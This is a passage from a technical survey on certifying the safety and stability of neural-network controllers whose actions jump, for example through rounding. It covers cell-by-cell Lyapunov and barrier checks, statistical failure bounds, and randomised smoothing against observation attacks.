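Verifiers for continuous networks have improved too. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) treats the whole loop over many time steps as one large network, in which copies of the controller alternate with the plant's equations. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, passes linear upper and lower bounds through this network. Unlike a sequence of boxes, these bounds preserve information about how later states depend on earlier ones. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER divides the problem in two and bounds each half separately, which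 is called *branch-and-bound*. It can divide either the input range of a neuron or the range of a state variable at any time step. Policy cells also divide the states at every step, but they do so where the action jumps, whereas CLIPPER divides where it estimates the bounds will improve most.

On a standard set of 12 problems, CLIPPER certified six of the eight controllers that meet their specification, including one for cruise control, which took half a second. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five competing tools could certify the spacecraft docking problem. ReachECO certified different docking controllers against a different specification, and those controllers were built so that their actions are constant on known cells. CLIPPER also replaces the plant's differential equations with discrete time steps, so its certificates do not cover the motion between steps.

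It is unclear whether CLIPPER's software accepts a rounded network. The method allows any activation function in the controller, and its bounds require only a pair of linear functions that enclose each nonlinear operation. A quantizer has such a pair, half a quantization step above and below its input. Dividing a neuron's range at every rounding threshold would make its output constant on each part and the bounds exact. But an 8-bit neuron can have 255 thresholds, while a ReLU has a single kink, so a fully quantized network could need far more divisions than a ReLU network. If the policy rounds only a few measurements at its input, the policy cells already provide the necessary divisions.

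## Lyapunov and barrier conditions for policies that jump

Reachable-set tools follow the closed loop for as many steps as the proof needs. With a Lyapunov or barrier function, a verifier has to examine only a single step, because induction covers the rest. In discrete time, the Lyapunov condition is

V(f(x, π(x), w)) − V(x) ≤ −ζ  for every x in R outside T and every allowed w.

Here f gives the next state, R is the region under study, T is a smaller region around the target, and ζ > 0 is a fixed amount. If V is never negative and no trajectory leaves R, the state enters T within V(x₀)/ζ steps. The proof uses the policy's action at each state without comparing actions at different states, so the policy may jump. Only the grid test needed a Lipschitz constant, to cover the states between grid points.

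The fixed amount ζ is more important for a policy that jumps than for a continuous one. If V and the loop are continuous and V falls at every state of a closed, bounded region, then there is a smallest fall, and it is positive. A jump can break this link. Consider the loop

x⁺ = 1 + (x − 1)/2 if x > 1,  x⁺ = 0 if x ≤ 1.

|x| falls at every nonzero state. Yet from x = 2 the trajectory runs 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, … and approaches 1, not 0, because the falls shrink to nothing near the jump.

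### Checking one cell at a time

A verifier can avoid the policy's Lipschitz constant by treating each action separately. Let Cᵢ be the policy cell with action uᵢ, including its boundary. The verifier then has to prove

V(f(x, uᵢ, w)) − V(x) ≤ −ζ  for every x in Cᵢ outside T and every allowed w.

Since uᵢ is a constant, this expression contains only V and the plant, which are usually continuous. A state on a shared boundary belongs to several cells, so the verifier tests it with each of their actions, and the result holds for every tie-breaking rule. This also catches the faulty loop above, where the upper formula maps 1 to itself and so V does not decrease.

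For the running example with V = |x|, the cells give these results:

| Range of \|x\| | Size of action | Largest possible change in \|x\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/7 | 0 | +0.079 |
| 1/7 to 3/7 | 0.2 | −0.064 |
| 3/7 to 5/7 | 0.4 | −0.207 |
| 5/7 to 1 | 0.6 | −0.350 |

Each further cell adds 1/7 to the guaranteed decrease, so the condition holds everywhere outside the dead zone. The grid test, with its offset for the jump, stopped at 0.71, or at 0.43 when it used separate constants for state and action.

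Inside the dead zone the condition fails at every state, because the policy does nothing and the disturbance can push the state outwards. No other V would make the condition hold everywhere, because the loop never stops moving and a nonnegative function cannot decrease by a fixed amount forever. T must therefore contain the dead zone and slightly more, since the condition also fails at the boundary state 1/7 with action 0. The interval |x| ≤ 0.143 is large enough.

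A trajectory that reaches T may leave it again, so the verifier bounds where it can go by computing the largest value of V one step after a state in T. Here that value is 0.2214, which gives the same invariant interval as the reachable sets. The guarantee on speed is looser. From x = 0.9, the guaranteed decrease of 0.064 per step brings the state into T within 12 steps, whereas the reachable sets shrank to ±0.2214 in four.

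Several methods can bound the change in V over a cell. Interval arithmetic bounds V(x⁺) and V(x) separately. Between 1/7 and 3/7, the next state has size at most 0.364 and the present one at least 0.143, so the bound on the change is +0.221 and the test fails. It succeeds after the verifier splits the cell into five equal pieces. Linear bounds account for both terms depending on the same x. They fail the test by only 0.0002 on the whole cell and pass it on each half. A mixed-integer program finds the exact maximum and, with the rounding constraints given earlier, can treat all cells at once.

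Barrier conditions work the same way. Suppose |x| must not exceed 0.25, and let h(x) = 0.25 − |x|. The safe set h ≥ 0 is invariant if h(x⁺) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0. With action 0, |x⁺| is at most 0.2214, so h stays above 0.028. With an action of size 0.2, h stays above 0.1. The condition needs no exemption around the target, because h may shrink as long as it stays nonnegative.

### Borrowing a Lyapunov function from a predictive controller

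Finding V is often harder than checking it. A model predictive controller can supply one, since the cost J*(x) of its best plan from state x falls along its own trajectories under standard assumptions. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, use this cost to certify a neural network that imitates such a controller. They check

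J*(x⁺) − J*(x) ≤ −ε|x|²

when the network, not the original controller, chooses the action. The plant is linear. Computing J* requires solving an optimization problem, so they replace that problem with its optimality conditions, using one yes-or-no variable for each inequality constraint. Each ReLU neuron adds another such variable. The result is a mixed-integer program with a quadratic objective, and the condition holds if its minimum is not negative.

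They compared this direct check with a test by Fabiani and Goulart that uses Lipschitz constants. The plant was a double integrator, with position and velocity as its state and acceleration as its action. To prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the target, the older test requires the network's action to stay within 0.1673 of the original controller's. To prove convergence to the target itself, it requires the difference between the two actions to stay below 0.0010 near the target and to have a Lipschitz constant below 0.0436. Sufficiently large networks met the first requirement, but none met the second. The Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude too large.

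The direct check proved asymptotic stability even for some small networks that had failed the first requirement. It could not do so for networks with a single hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, and Schwan and colleagues attribute this to chance in training. The drawback is computing time. The quadratic program is harder in principle than a linear one, and the time to compute even the simpler worst-case difference between the two policies grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

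For a rounded network, the older test cannot prove convergence to the target, because the difference between a continuous policy and a rounded one has no finite Lipschitz constant. The theorem behind the direct check also assumes a continuous policy that outputs zero at the target, but the decrease argument does not need continuity. If J* falls at every state of a set {J* ≤ c}, no trajectory leaves that set. With a dead zone and an unstable plant, the decrease inequality is false near the target, so the check would have to exempt a region T.

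The encoding also needs a small change. Schwan and colleagues require linear constraints, with finitely many binary variables, that describe the policy's graph exactly. Such constraints can only describe a graph that contains all its limit points, and the graph of a step function omits one of the two levels at each jump. Their definition therefore excludes rounding, but constraints that allow both levels at a jump are sound, and solvers can handle them.

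Their other test is easier to apply to a quantized network because it uses only the largest difference between the two policies. For a power converter, they designed a predictive controller that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in its action. A network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons deviated from it by at most 0.073. The remaining 0.027 would cover rounding the output to steps of up to 0.054, since the rounding error is at most half a step, provided that no other disturbance needs the same margin. Near the target, their combined policy switches to a linear formula, and the action may jump at the switch. If the hardware also rounded that formula's output, the guarantee of convergence to the target would no longer hold.

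### Learned Lyapunov functions that stop short of the target

One can train V and the policy together when there is no predictive controller to imitate. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) does this with a ReLU network for each. A fast gradient search finds states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and adds them to the training data. A slower mixed-integer program provides the final proof, encoding both networks exactly and enclosing a nonlinear plant between piecewise linear bounds.

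Numerical checks become unreliable near the target, where V and its changes are tiny, so many methods leave out a small region or tolerate small violations. Wu and colleagues worked out what such a proof still guarantees. They require V to be positive and to fall by more than ζ outside a box of radius ε around the target. They also require a set {V ≤ ρ} from which no single step leaves the region they checked. From this they derive three conclusions:

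1. Every trajectory that starts in the set reaches the small box in finite time.
2. If ε is small enough, the trajectory then stays in a somewhat larger region and returns to the box infinitely often.
3. By choosing ε small enough, a designer can make the final region as small as desired.

The proof of the first conclusion does not use the policy's Lipschitz constant, so it covers rounded policies. The second proof uses the constant to limit how far one step can carry the state out of the box. For a rounded policy, a direct bound on that distance can replace the constant, such as the 0.2214 in the running example. The third conclusion is false for a policy with a fixed rounding step on an unstable plant. With V = |x|, decrease cannot be proved there for an ε smaller than the dead zone, and the loop does not settle at the target whichever V is chosen.

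On a path-tracking task, the method was about ten times as fast as earlier neural Lyapunov methods and certified a region about ten times as large. It was also the first automated method to produce provably stable controllers for the cart and pole and for a simplified vertical-takeoff aircraft. All these policies were continuous. Rounding constraints would fit into the same mixed-integer program but would add integer variables.

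### What α,β-CROWN can check

Mixed-integer programs handle piecewise linear networks, but their solvers make little use of graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier, covers more functions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it for control problems. The user writes the whole condition, including the policy, the plant and V, as one chain of elementary operations. The verifier computes linear bounds on the result over a box of states and tightens them by branch-and-bound, processing tens of thousands of subproblems at once.

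The program accepts only boxes as input regions, whereas a Lyapunov proof usually concerns a set {V < ρ}. Requiring V to fall over an entire box B would often fail in the corners, even when a valid certificate exists. Li and colleagues therefore check the following statement at every state in B:

(V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B), or V(x) ≥ ρ.

States outside the set automatically satisfy the condition through its second alternative. From a state inside the set, V falls by at least a fraction κ and the next state stays in the box B. The part of {V < ρ} inside B is therefore invariant, and every trajectory in it converges to the target.

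The same approach handles Lyapunov conditions in continuous time, barrier functions, and reachable sets. It also handles contraction, which means that any two trajectories approach each other, but the contraction theorem requires a continuous loop. Even without that requirement, a rounded policy could not satisfy the theorem's inequality, because one step generally moves two states on either side of a threshold a fixed distance apart, however close they start.

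The published selection of supported operations includes ReLU, tanh, maxima and trigonometric functions, but no rounding, sign or floor function. The method can accept any operation for which a program can compute linear bounds, so a developer could add rounding. For a policy that rounds only its output, no new operation is necessary. Let v be the network's output before rounding, uᵢ one of the levels and Δ the quantizer step. For each level, the user can ask the verifier to prove, at every state in B, that at least one of these statements is true:

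- V(f(x, uᵢ)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and f(x, uᵢ) is in B
- V(x) ≥ ρ
- v > uᵢ + Δ/2, or v < uᵢ − Δ/2
- x is in the exempted region T.

The third statement exempts every state outside the cell. Its inequalities are strict, so a state exactly on the threshold between two levels is not exempt for either, and the verifier has to test both actions. A separate bound on V one step after T then shows where trajectories end up. A single 8-bit action requires 256 cell checks, and two require 65,536 unless most combinations cannot occur in the region. Rounding inside the network is harder to handle because simple inequalities on v no longer define the cells.

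A cheaper option is to treat the rounding error as a disturbance. One theorem in the tutorial by Li and colleagues allows V to rise by an amount that depends on the disturbance:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),  ψ(w) ≤ ν.

If ν/κ ≤ ρ and no step leaves the box, the state never leaves {V ≤ ρ}. In the running example, |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.15, where rounding contributes at most 0.1 and w at most 0.05. With κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.15, the theorem gives |x| ≤ 0.3, the same as the earlier half-step bound. This bound takes a single check, and checking each action separately lowers it to 0.2214.

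### Barrier functions in continuous time

In continuous time, the barrier condition that Li and colleagues verify is

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x)  wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

where ∇h is the gradient of h, f is now the state's velocity and α is a positive constant. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. For a rounded policy, the verifier can again check each cell with its own action. If the inequality holds for both velocities at a threshold, it also holds for every average of them, since the left-hand side is linear in the velocity. The check therefore covers the sliding motions that Filippov solutions allow.

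That argument requires h to have a gradient at the threshold, but a ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues instead check each linear region of h that the boundary h = 0 crosses, testing whether the velocity points out of the safe set anywhere on that part of the boundary. Their condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so a violation proves that the safe set is not invariant. It also takes less computation than an earlier exact condition, which could require checking up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of regions where n linear regions meet. The new condition requires checking at most n regions.

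Their theorem assumes a locally Lipschitz velocity, so it does not apply to a policy that jumps. For a digital controller, the discrete-time condition is better anyway, because the controller keeps applying an action for a while after the state has crossed into another cell, and the continuous-time condition does not test that combination of state and action. A separate bound on the motion between samples completes the proof.

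### Random disturbances

If rare disturbances are large, a worst-case guarantee may be impossible or useless, and a bound on the probability of failure is more informative. The reach-avoid supermartingale V from the grid test gives such a bound. V starts at no more than 1 and has to decrease only on average. If V is at least λ at every unsafe state, the loop reaches its target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

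Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, state this result without assuming that the closed loop is continuous. V itself must be continuous, and the state must remain in a known set whatever the disturbance. For a rounded policy, the verifier can therefore prove

E[V(f(x, uᵢ, w))] ≤ V(x) − ε

on each cell, with the boundary included.

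The verifier can also keep the grid. Within a cell the action is constant, so the policy's Lipschitz constant drops out of the margin, which becomes τ·L_V(L_f + 1), or 2.2τ in the running example. The same factor of 2.2 produced a false certificate earlier, when someone entered a slope of zero for the policy. The verifier now avoids that error by testing each grid point with every action that occurs within τ of it. In the earlier case, the neighbourhood of 0.15 ran from 0.12 to 0.18 and included part of the dead zone, where the action is 0. With that action, the next state from 0.15 is 0.18 before the disturbance, so |x| rises and the test correctly fails.

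To see what probability this can prove, suppose that gusts sometimes hit the running example. In 99% of steps, w is uniformly distributed between −0.05 and 0.05. In the other 1%, it is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The loop starts with |x| ≤ 0.3 and succeeds if it reaches the dead zone before |x| reaches 1.5. The state never exceeds 2.2, so the known set exists. Take V = |x|/0.3. In every cell outside the dead zone, |x| falls by at least 0.10 on average, even with the gusts. V is at most 1 at the start and at least 5 at the unsafe states, which proves that the loop succeeds with a probability of at least 80%.

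A steeper function proves much more. With

V(x) = e^(4(|x| − 0.3)),

V falls by at least 4.8% on average per step and is at least 121 at the unsafe states, which raises the guaranteed probability to 99.2%. For both functions, a verifier has to check only the two ends of each cell, because the average change in the first function and the average ratio of new value to old in the second are convex within a cell.

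The second function also fits a variant in which V must fall by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount. Žikelić and colleagues proved that the two variants are equivalent, and that the percentage form gives a strictly better bound on the probability of failure, lower by an exponential factor.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no bounded set is certain to contain the next state. Cao and colleagues compare conditions that do not require such a set. One uses a function v whose expected value does not decrease at any step before the loop reaches its target. The function is at least p at the starting states, at most 1 at the target and at most 0 outside the safe set. If the loop is certain to eventually leave the safe states outside the target, such a function exists exactly when the probability of reaching the target safely is at least p. This condition also concerns only one step, so it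 can be checked cell by cell.

### Stability that a tiny disturbance destroys

A serious objection to certifying discontinuous policies this way is that a loop can be stable in the exact model but lose stability under an arbitrarily small disturbance. Grimm, Tuna and colleagues demonstrated this for predictive controllers in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (2004). An earlier paper by the same group, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), traces the problem to state constraints, or to short planning horizons combined with constraints on where a plan must end.

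A plant with two state variables is enough to show how a short horizon and a terminal constraint can do this:

x₁⁺ = x₁(1 − u),  x₂⁺ = |x|·u,  0 ≤ u ≤ 1,

where |x| is the distance of the state from zero. The controller plans two steps ahead. Its plan must end exactly at zero, and it minimizes the sum of the present distance and the next one. If x₁ is not zero, the only possible plan is u = 1 followed by u = 0. If x₁ is zero, the best plan starts with u = 0. The policy therefore outputs 0 on the line x₁ = 0 and 1 everywhere else, and every state reaches zero within two steps:

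(x₁, x₂) → (0, |x|) → (0, 0).

If the sensor reads x₁ = 0.001 when the true value is 0, the policy outputs 1 and the state stays at (0, 1) for as long as the error lasts. An error of one billionth would have the same effect.

This loop has two natural candidates for a Lyapunov function. The first is the cost of the controller's plan, which is 2|x| off the line and |x| on it. It falls by |x| at every step but is discontinuous. The second, |x| + |x₁|, is continuous and falls at every nonzero state, but off the line it falls only by |x₁|, which can be arbitrarily small.

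No continuous function V can fall by a definite amount here. The state (d, 1) moves to (0, √(1 + d²)), and both states approach (0, 1) as d approaches 0, so the drop in V between them must shrink to zero. Kellett and Teel (2006), in *On the Robustness of KL-stability for Difference Inclusions*, prove that a continuous Lyapunov function implies robust stability, and that robust stability is equivalent to the existence of a smooth Lyapunov function. In this theory, a Lyapunov function must fall by a definite amount at each distance from the target, which rules out |x| + |x₁|.

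Besides settling ties, the rule of testing both actions on shared boundaries can therefore prevent a loop from being certified. In the example, the line x₁ = 0 is the boundary of the cell with action 1. The state (0, 1) does not move under that action, so a verifier that follows the rule rejects every V. In *On robustness of stability and Lyapunov functions for discontinuous difference equations*, Kellett and Teel (2002) similarly replace a discontinuous loop with one that may have several next states, and use it to determine when stability is robust.

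An engineer also needs to know how large a disturbance the loop tolerates. The best way to find out is to include the disturbance in the condition, as the running example does with w, and require a margin. If V has Lipschitz constant L_V and falls by at least ζ, it still falls under any additional disturbance that moves the next state by less than ζ/L_V. The designer chooses V, so L_V is available even when the policy has no Lipschitz constant. In the running example ζ = 0.064 and L_V = 1, so V would still fall outside the dead zone if the limit on w rose from 0.05 to just under 0.114.

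Sensor errors must be handled separately because they can change the action. The verifier can enlarge each cell by the largest possible error and test the cell's action throughout the enlarged cell. At the threshold 3/7, the actions on both sides reduce |x|, so |x| still decreases if an error selects the wrong one. At 1/7, one of the two actions is zero, so the exempted region has to grow by the size of the error.

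Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, applies the same idea to predictive controllers with a condition of the form

V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − α(|x|) + σ(|w|),

where α and σ are zero at zero and increase from there. Together with an invariant set, this proves that a small disturbance causes only a small deviation. Neither the controller's action nor the cost of its best plan has to be continuous. The proof instead uses the fact that the cost of a fixed plan changes continuously with the state. After a small disturbance, the controller can reuse the rest of its old plan, which still ends in the permitted terminal region. In the fragile example the terminal region is a single point, so the old plan no longer qualifies.

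The theory also covers actuators with discrete settings, such as the gears of a car or a bank of heaters that are either on or off. The set of actions only has to include the one that holds the plant at its target. But Rawlings points out that the continuous actuators must be able to stabilize the plant by themselves near the target, because the theory applies only if actions there are small. The running example does not meet this requirement because it has no continuous actuator.

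## Statistical guarantees and randomised policies

Every proof so far uses equations for the plant, and most also use the policy's weights or cells, but a buyer may have neither. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers vendors who protect their intellectual property by delivering a policy as a sealed program or a remote service, so the buyer can only send measurements and receive actions. The buyer can still run the closed loop many times and count the failures. This gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, but it treats the policy as a black box, so jumps in the policy's output don't affect it.

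### Counting failures

Suppose each run fails with an unknown probability p, independently of the others. Then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound after n runs without a failure:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 1,000 the bound is 0.299%. *Physical AI* gives 13.9% for 20 runs and 5.8% for 50. The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. If many engineers repeated the whole test, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true failure probability.

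If k runs fail, the *Clopper–Pearson bound* is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the bound to 0.47%. GS and colleagues use it because the normal approximation is inaccurate when the failure rate is near zero. With no failures, that approximation gives a margin of error of zero, which would wrongly imply that the policy never fails.

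A record of 1,000 runs without a failure is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A policy with a 0.299% chance of failing on each run still has a 5% chance of producing such a record. The original Car2D controller, which had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, could still crash about once in 335 runs. To bound the failure probability at one in a million with 95% confidence, an engineer needs about three million runs without a failure.

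A policy can avoid every safety violation by ending each run at once, so GS and colleagues count a run as failed if it misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. They repeat the test over a grid of sensor and actuator noise levels, and approve the policy at the levels where the bound on the failure rate stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%. With that limit and 90% confidence, each noise level needs 45 runs without a failure. But each bound has its own 10% chance of being wrong, so a buyer who wants 90% confidence in a whole map of 20 noise levels needs about 104 such runs at each level.

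The calculation also fails if the runs are not independent. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before each run and draw a new starting state and new noise. Independence is harder to achieve with hardware. *Physical AI* warns that shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation can correlate the trials.

In the version of the running example with rare gusts, the supermartingale gave an upper bound of 0.8% on the failure probability. The loop fails only if two gusts hit it in quick succession, which happens in fewer than one run in 10,000. A test of 1,000 runs would therefore very likely give a tighter bound of 0.3%, without requiring any knowledge of the plant. But the 0.3% bounds only the average failure probability over the starting states in the test, while the 0.8% holds for every starting state with |x| ≤ 0.3.

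### Scenario bounds and conformal prediction

Counting failures requires a safety limit fixed in advance. An engineer could instead set the limit from the data, by recording the largest |x| in each of 1,000 runs of the running example and taking the largest of these values, r. No run exceeded r, but only because the engineer chose r that way. The *scenario approach*, a theory that Marco Campi and Simone Garatti did much to develop, bounds the probability that a new run exceeds such a limit. Here a single run determines r, and the other 999 serve as tests that r passed. With 95% confidence, a new run exceeds r with a probability of at most 0.3%, the same as for a limit chosen beforehand. The bound weakens as more runs are needed to determine the result.

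Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) apply this idea to Lyapunov-like and barrier functions in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*. They draw starting states independently from a fixed distribution, record the trajectories, and train a neural network V to satisfy the certificate conditions along them. Their algorithm also records a *compression set*, a subset of the trajectories from which it would have learned the same V. They use the size of this set to bound the probability that V violates its conditions on a new trajectory.

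The table shows their results for a system with two state variables, using 1,000 trajectories and 99.999% confidence. They also computed the direct bound by counting failures.

| Property | Bound with a learned certificate | Time | Bound from counting failures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 2.6% | 4.4 hours | 1.1% | 2.5 s |
| Stays safe | 4.4% | 2.1 hours | 1.1% | 6 s |
| Reaches the goal and stays safe | 3.5% | 4.1 hours | 1.1% | 6 s |

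Counting unsafe trajectories is faster than learning a certificate and gives a better bound. The gap between the bounds widened when Rickard and colleagues enlarged the unsafe region so that some trajectories entered it. About 1.3% of new trajectories were unsafe, and counting gave a bound of 3.8%, while the certificate gave 38.7%. The learned certificate is useful mainly for other purposes, such as designing a controller, which they name as their next aim.

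In discrete time, their theorem doesn't require a Lipschitz constant or a continuous closed loop, so it covers rounded policies. It does require that every individual trajectory have probability zero. A continuous distribution of starting states ensures this, but a log that stores only coarsely rounded sensor readings may contain the same trajectory twice.

*Conformal prediction* addresses a similar question under a weaker assumption than independence. It requires only that the runs be *exchangeable*, which means every order of the runs is equally likely. If r is again the largest deviation in 1,000 runs, the next run's deviation is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001, so the probability that it exceeds r is at most 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

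The conformal bound of 0.1% is lower than the scenario bound of 0.3% because it averages over both the recorded runs and the new one. An unlucky set of recorded runs can produce an r that later runs exceed much more often than 0.1% of the time. The scenario bound limits the failure probability for the particular r the engineer obtained, and its 95% confidence level allows for the chance of an unlucky set. The conformal bound is enough for a single prediction, but an engineer who will use the same r for years needs the scenario bound.

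### Adversaries and changed starting conditions

All three bounds assume that future runs come from the same source as the recorded ones. If only one disturbance sequence in 1,000 makes the loop fail, it barely affects the bounds, but an adversary can choose such a sequence every time. For this reason, random tests of the cart and pole underestimated the worst deviation by a factor of six.

A change in starting conditions has the same effect. Suppose a policy has one cell with a disastrous action, and one test run in 1,000 starts there. There is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 runs starts in that cell, in which case the engineer obtains a bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if the machine later always starts in that cell, it will always fail.

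If a change in conditions makes no set of runs more than c times as likely as before, the failure probability grows by at most a factor of c. With c = 10, the bound of 0.3% becomes 3%. No finite c covers starting states that never occurred in the tests, or an adversary who can pick a single run.

### Where a Lipschitz constant comes back

Some data-driven methods offer a barrier function that is valid at every state, not just on most trajectories. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) sorts the guarantees in this field into those that are statistical, those that use Lipschitz continuity, and those that use structure such as monotonicity. Rounding can destroy monotonicity as well as Lipschitz continuity. In the running example without disturbance, the unrounded loop's next state is 0.5x, which rises with x, while the rounded loop's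 next state drops by 0.2 at every threshold.

Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, look for a function B that resembles the reach-avoid supermartingale but may rise on average by up to c per step:

E[B(f(x, w))] ≤ B(x) + c  for every state x,

where f is the unknown closed loop. With λ again the level that B must reach at the unsafe states, the loop stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least 1 − (1 + cH)/λ. They can only test the inequality at sampled states, with sampled disturbances in place of the exact average, so they have to extend it to the states in between. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) shows how. It tightens every sampled constraint by

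L·ε^(1/n),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the constraints, n is the number of state variables and ε is a small probability that shrinks as the number of samples grows. The constraints on the starting and unsafe states contain only B. The inequality above also contains the next state, so a policy that jumps leaves it without a finite L. The grid test broke at the same point, and the same repair works, which is to treat each policy cell separately. But the engineer then has to know the cells, and the policy is no longer a black box.

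*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also needs the constants of the barrier function and of the closed loop. One option it gives is to estimate the closed-loop constant from sampled pairs of states, but this is as unsafe for a rounded policy as it was in the running example.

Even with a valid Lipschitz constant, extending a certificate to every state takes many samples. Rickard and colleagues ran an earlier method of this type on a model of an electric motor with two state variables, and it needed 257,149 samples to prove safety at every state with 99% confidence. Their own method used 1,000 trajectories at the same confidence, but guaranteed only that a new trajectory is safe with a probability of at least 99%. On a system with four state variables, the earlier method's confidence would have been practically zero even with 10¹⁹ samples.

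Continuous time brings the constant back even for the statistical guarantee. In Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, the constant covers the moments between recorded states. The barrier condition has to hold with an extra margin

d = t̄·M_f·(M_B·L_f + M_f·L_B),

where t̄ is the longest gap between recordings, M_f and M_B bound the sizes of the velocity and of the barrier's gradient, and L_f and L_B are the Lipschitz constants of the two. If the policy acts continuously and jumps, L_f is infinite. A digital controller avoids this, provided the recordings include every moment when its action changes. Between those moments the action is constant, and L_f depends only on the plant.

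### Smoothing a jump with noise

The methods above leave the policy unchanged. *Randomised smoothing* modifies it by adding Gaussian noise to each observation before the policy receives it. The underlying policy is still discontinuous, but the probability of each action now varies smoothly with the original observation.

A single threshold is enough to show why. Let a policy output 0 below θ and Δ above it, and add noise with standard deviation σ to its input y. The average action is Δ times the probability that the noisy input exceeds θ:

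ū(y) = Δ·Φ((y − θ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Differentiating gives

ū′(y) = Δ/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(y − θ)²/(2σ²)) ≤ Δ/(σ√(2π)).

In the running example, noise with σ = 0.05 on the measured state gives the average action a Lipschitz constant of 0.2/(0.05 × 2.507), or about 1.6. This calculation includes only the nearest threshold because the others are too far away to matter. With more noise, the effects of the thresholds overlap, and the constant falls towards 0.7, the slope of the unrounded policy.

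The noise also removes the offset from the grid test, because that test uses only the average of V. With V = |x|, the average next value changes by at most (1.2 + 1.6)τ over a distance τ, so the margin becomes 3.8τ instead of 3.04τ + 0.24. The verifier must include the noise when it computes the average, and the certificate is valid only for a controller that adds this noise.

Engineers have long used the same technique by adding a small signal, called *dither*, just before a quantizer. If the dither is uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, the average output equals the input exactly. For an input of 0.05 and a quantizer step of 0.2, the quantizer outputs 0.2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.05. With this dither and no disturbance, the average state in the running example halves at every time step, as in the unrounded loop, and the dead zone disappears on average.

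Dither improves the average, but individual runs do not settle. Each action is still a multiple of 0.2, and its error can now approach a whole step instead of half a step. The worst-case bound on |x| therefore weakens from 0.3 to 2 × (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.5.

The noise has to come before the first rounding. If the sensor has already rounded the state, noise added afterwards makes the average action a smooth function of the reading, but the reading still jumps as the state changes.

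### A guaranteed reward under attack

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, turned randomised smoothing into a guarantee for whole runs. An adversary may change every observation, and may choose each change after watching everything that has happened so far. The changes ε₁, ε₂, … must respect a total budget:

√(|ε₁|² + |ε₂|² + …) ≤ B.

If the noisy policy reaches some target, such as a minimum total reward, with a probability of at least p when nobody attacks it, then under attack it does so with a probability of at least

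Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof has three steps:

1. For any adversary that acts at random, some deterministic one does at least as much harm.
2. The worst case over all policies and plants is no worse than when the adversary spends the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation.
3. What remains is to compare two normal distributions whose centres are B apart, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, gives the formula.

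None of these steps assumes that the policy is continuous. The bound also covers an adversary who tampers with observations, whereas the sampling bounds cover no adversary. The theorem does not cover an adversary who disturbs the plant directly, or a change in starting conditions.

The budget covers the whole run, so the guarantee weakens as runs get longer. Suppose σ = 0.1, the policy succeeds 99% of the time without an attack, and the adversary shifts one measurement by 0.01 at every step. Over T steps, this attack uses a budget of 0.01√T.

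| Steps in a run | B/σ | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 91% |
| 400 | 2 | 63% |
| 900 | 3 | 25% |

An invariant set, by contrast, tolerates a bounded error at every step indefinitely. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale to full games of Pong, so their main experiment stopped after one point, or roughly 100 steps. They estimated the rewards from 10,000 runs of each noisy policy. On one-point Pong and a simulated cart and pole, the guaranteed reward against any attack within the budget was higher than the reward an ordinary policy earned under one actual attack.

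The main drawback is that the guarantee applies only to the noisy policy, so an engineer who removes the noise to improve performance loses it. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives tighter bounds, and finds that more noise makes the policy more robust but that too much lowers its reward. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained policies to do well under the noise, which raised the guaranteed reward to up to twice that of earlier training methods. They also report two practical limits. The guaranteed reward drops quickly to zero as the budget grows, and it is well below what the same policy earns without noise.

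*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) uses smoothing only in training and as a check, and adds no noise to the deployed policy. In simulation, teams of four robots had to find their way across a small grid. Under the strongest attack, the share of robots that reached their goals rose from 2.5% to 77.5%, with almost no loss when there was no attack. Ahmed notes that the certificate applies to the smoothed policy, not the deployed one. The 77.5% is therefore only a measurement against particular attacks, and a better attack might lower it.

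### Comparing a network with its compressed copy

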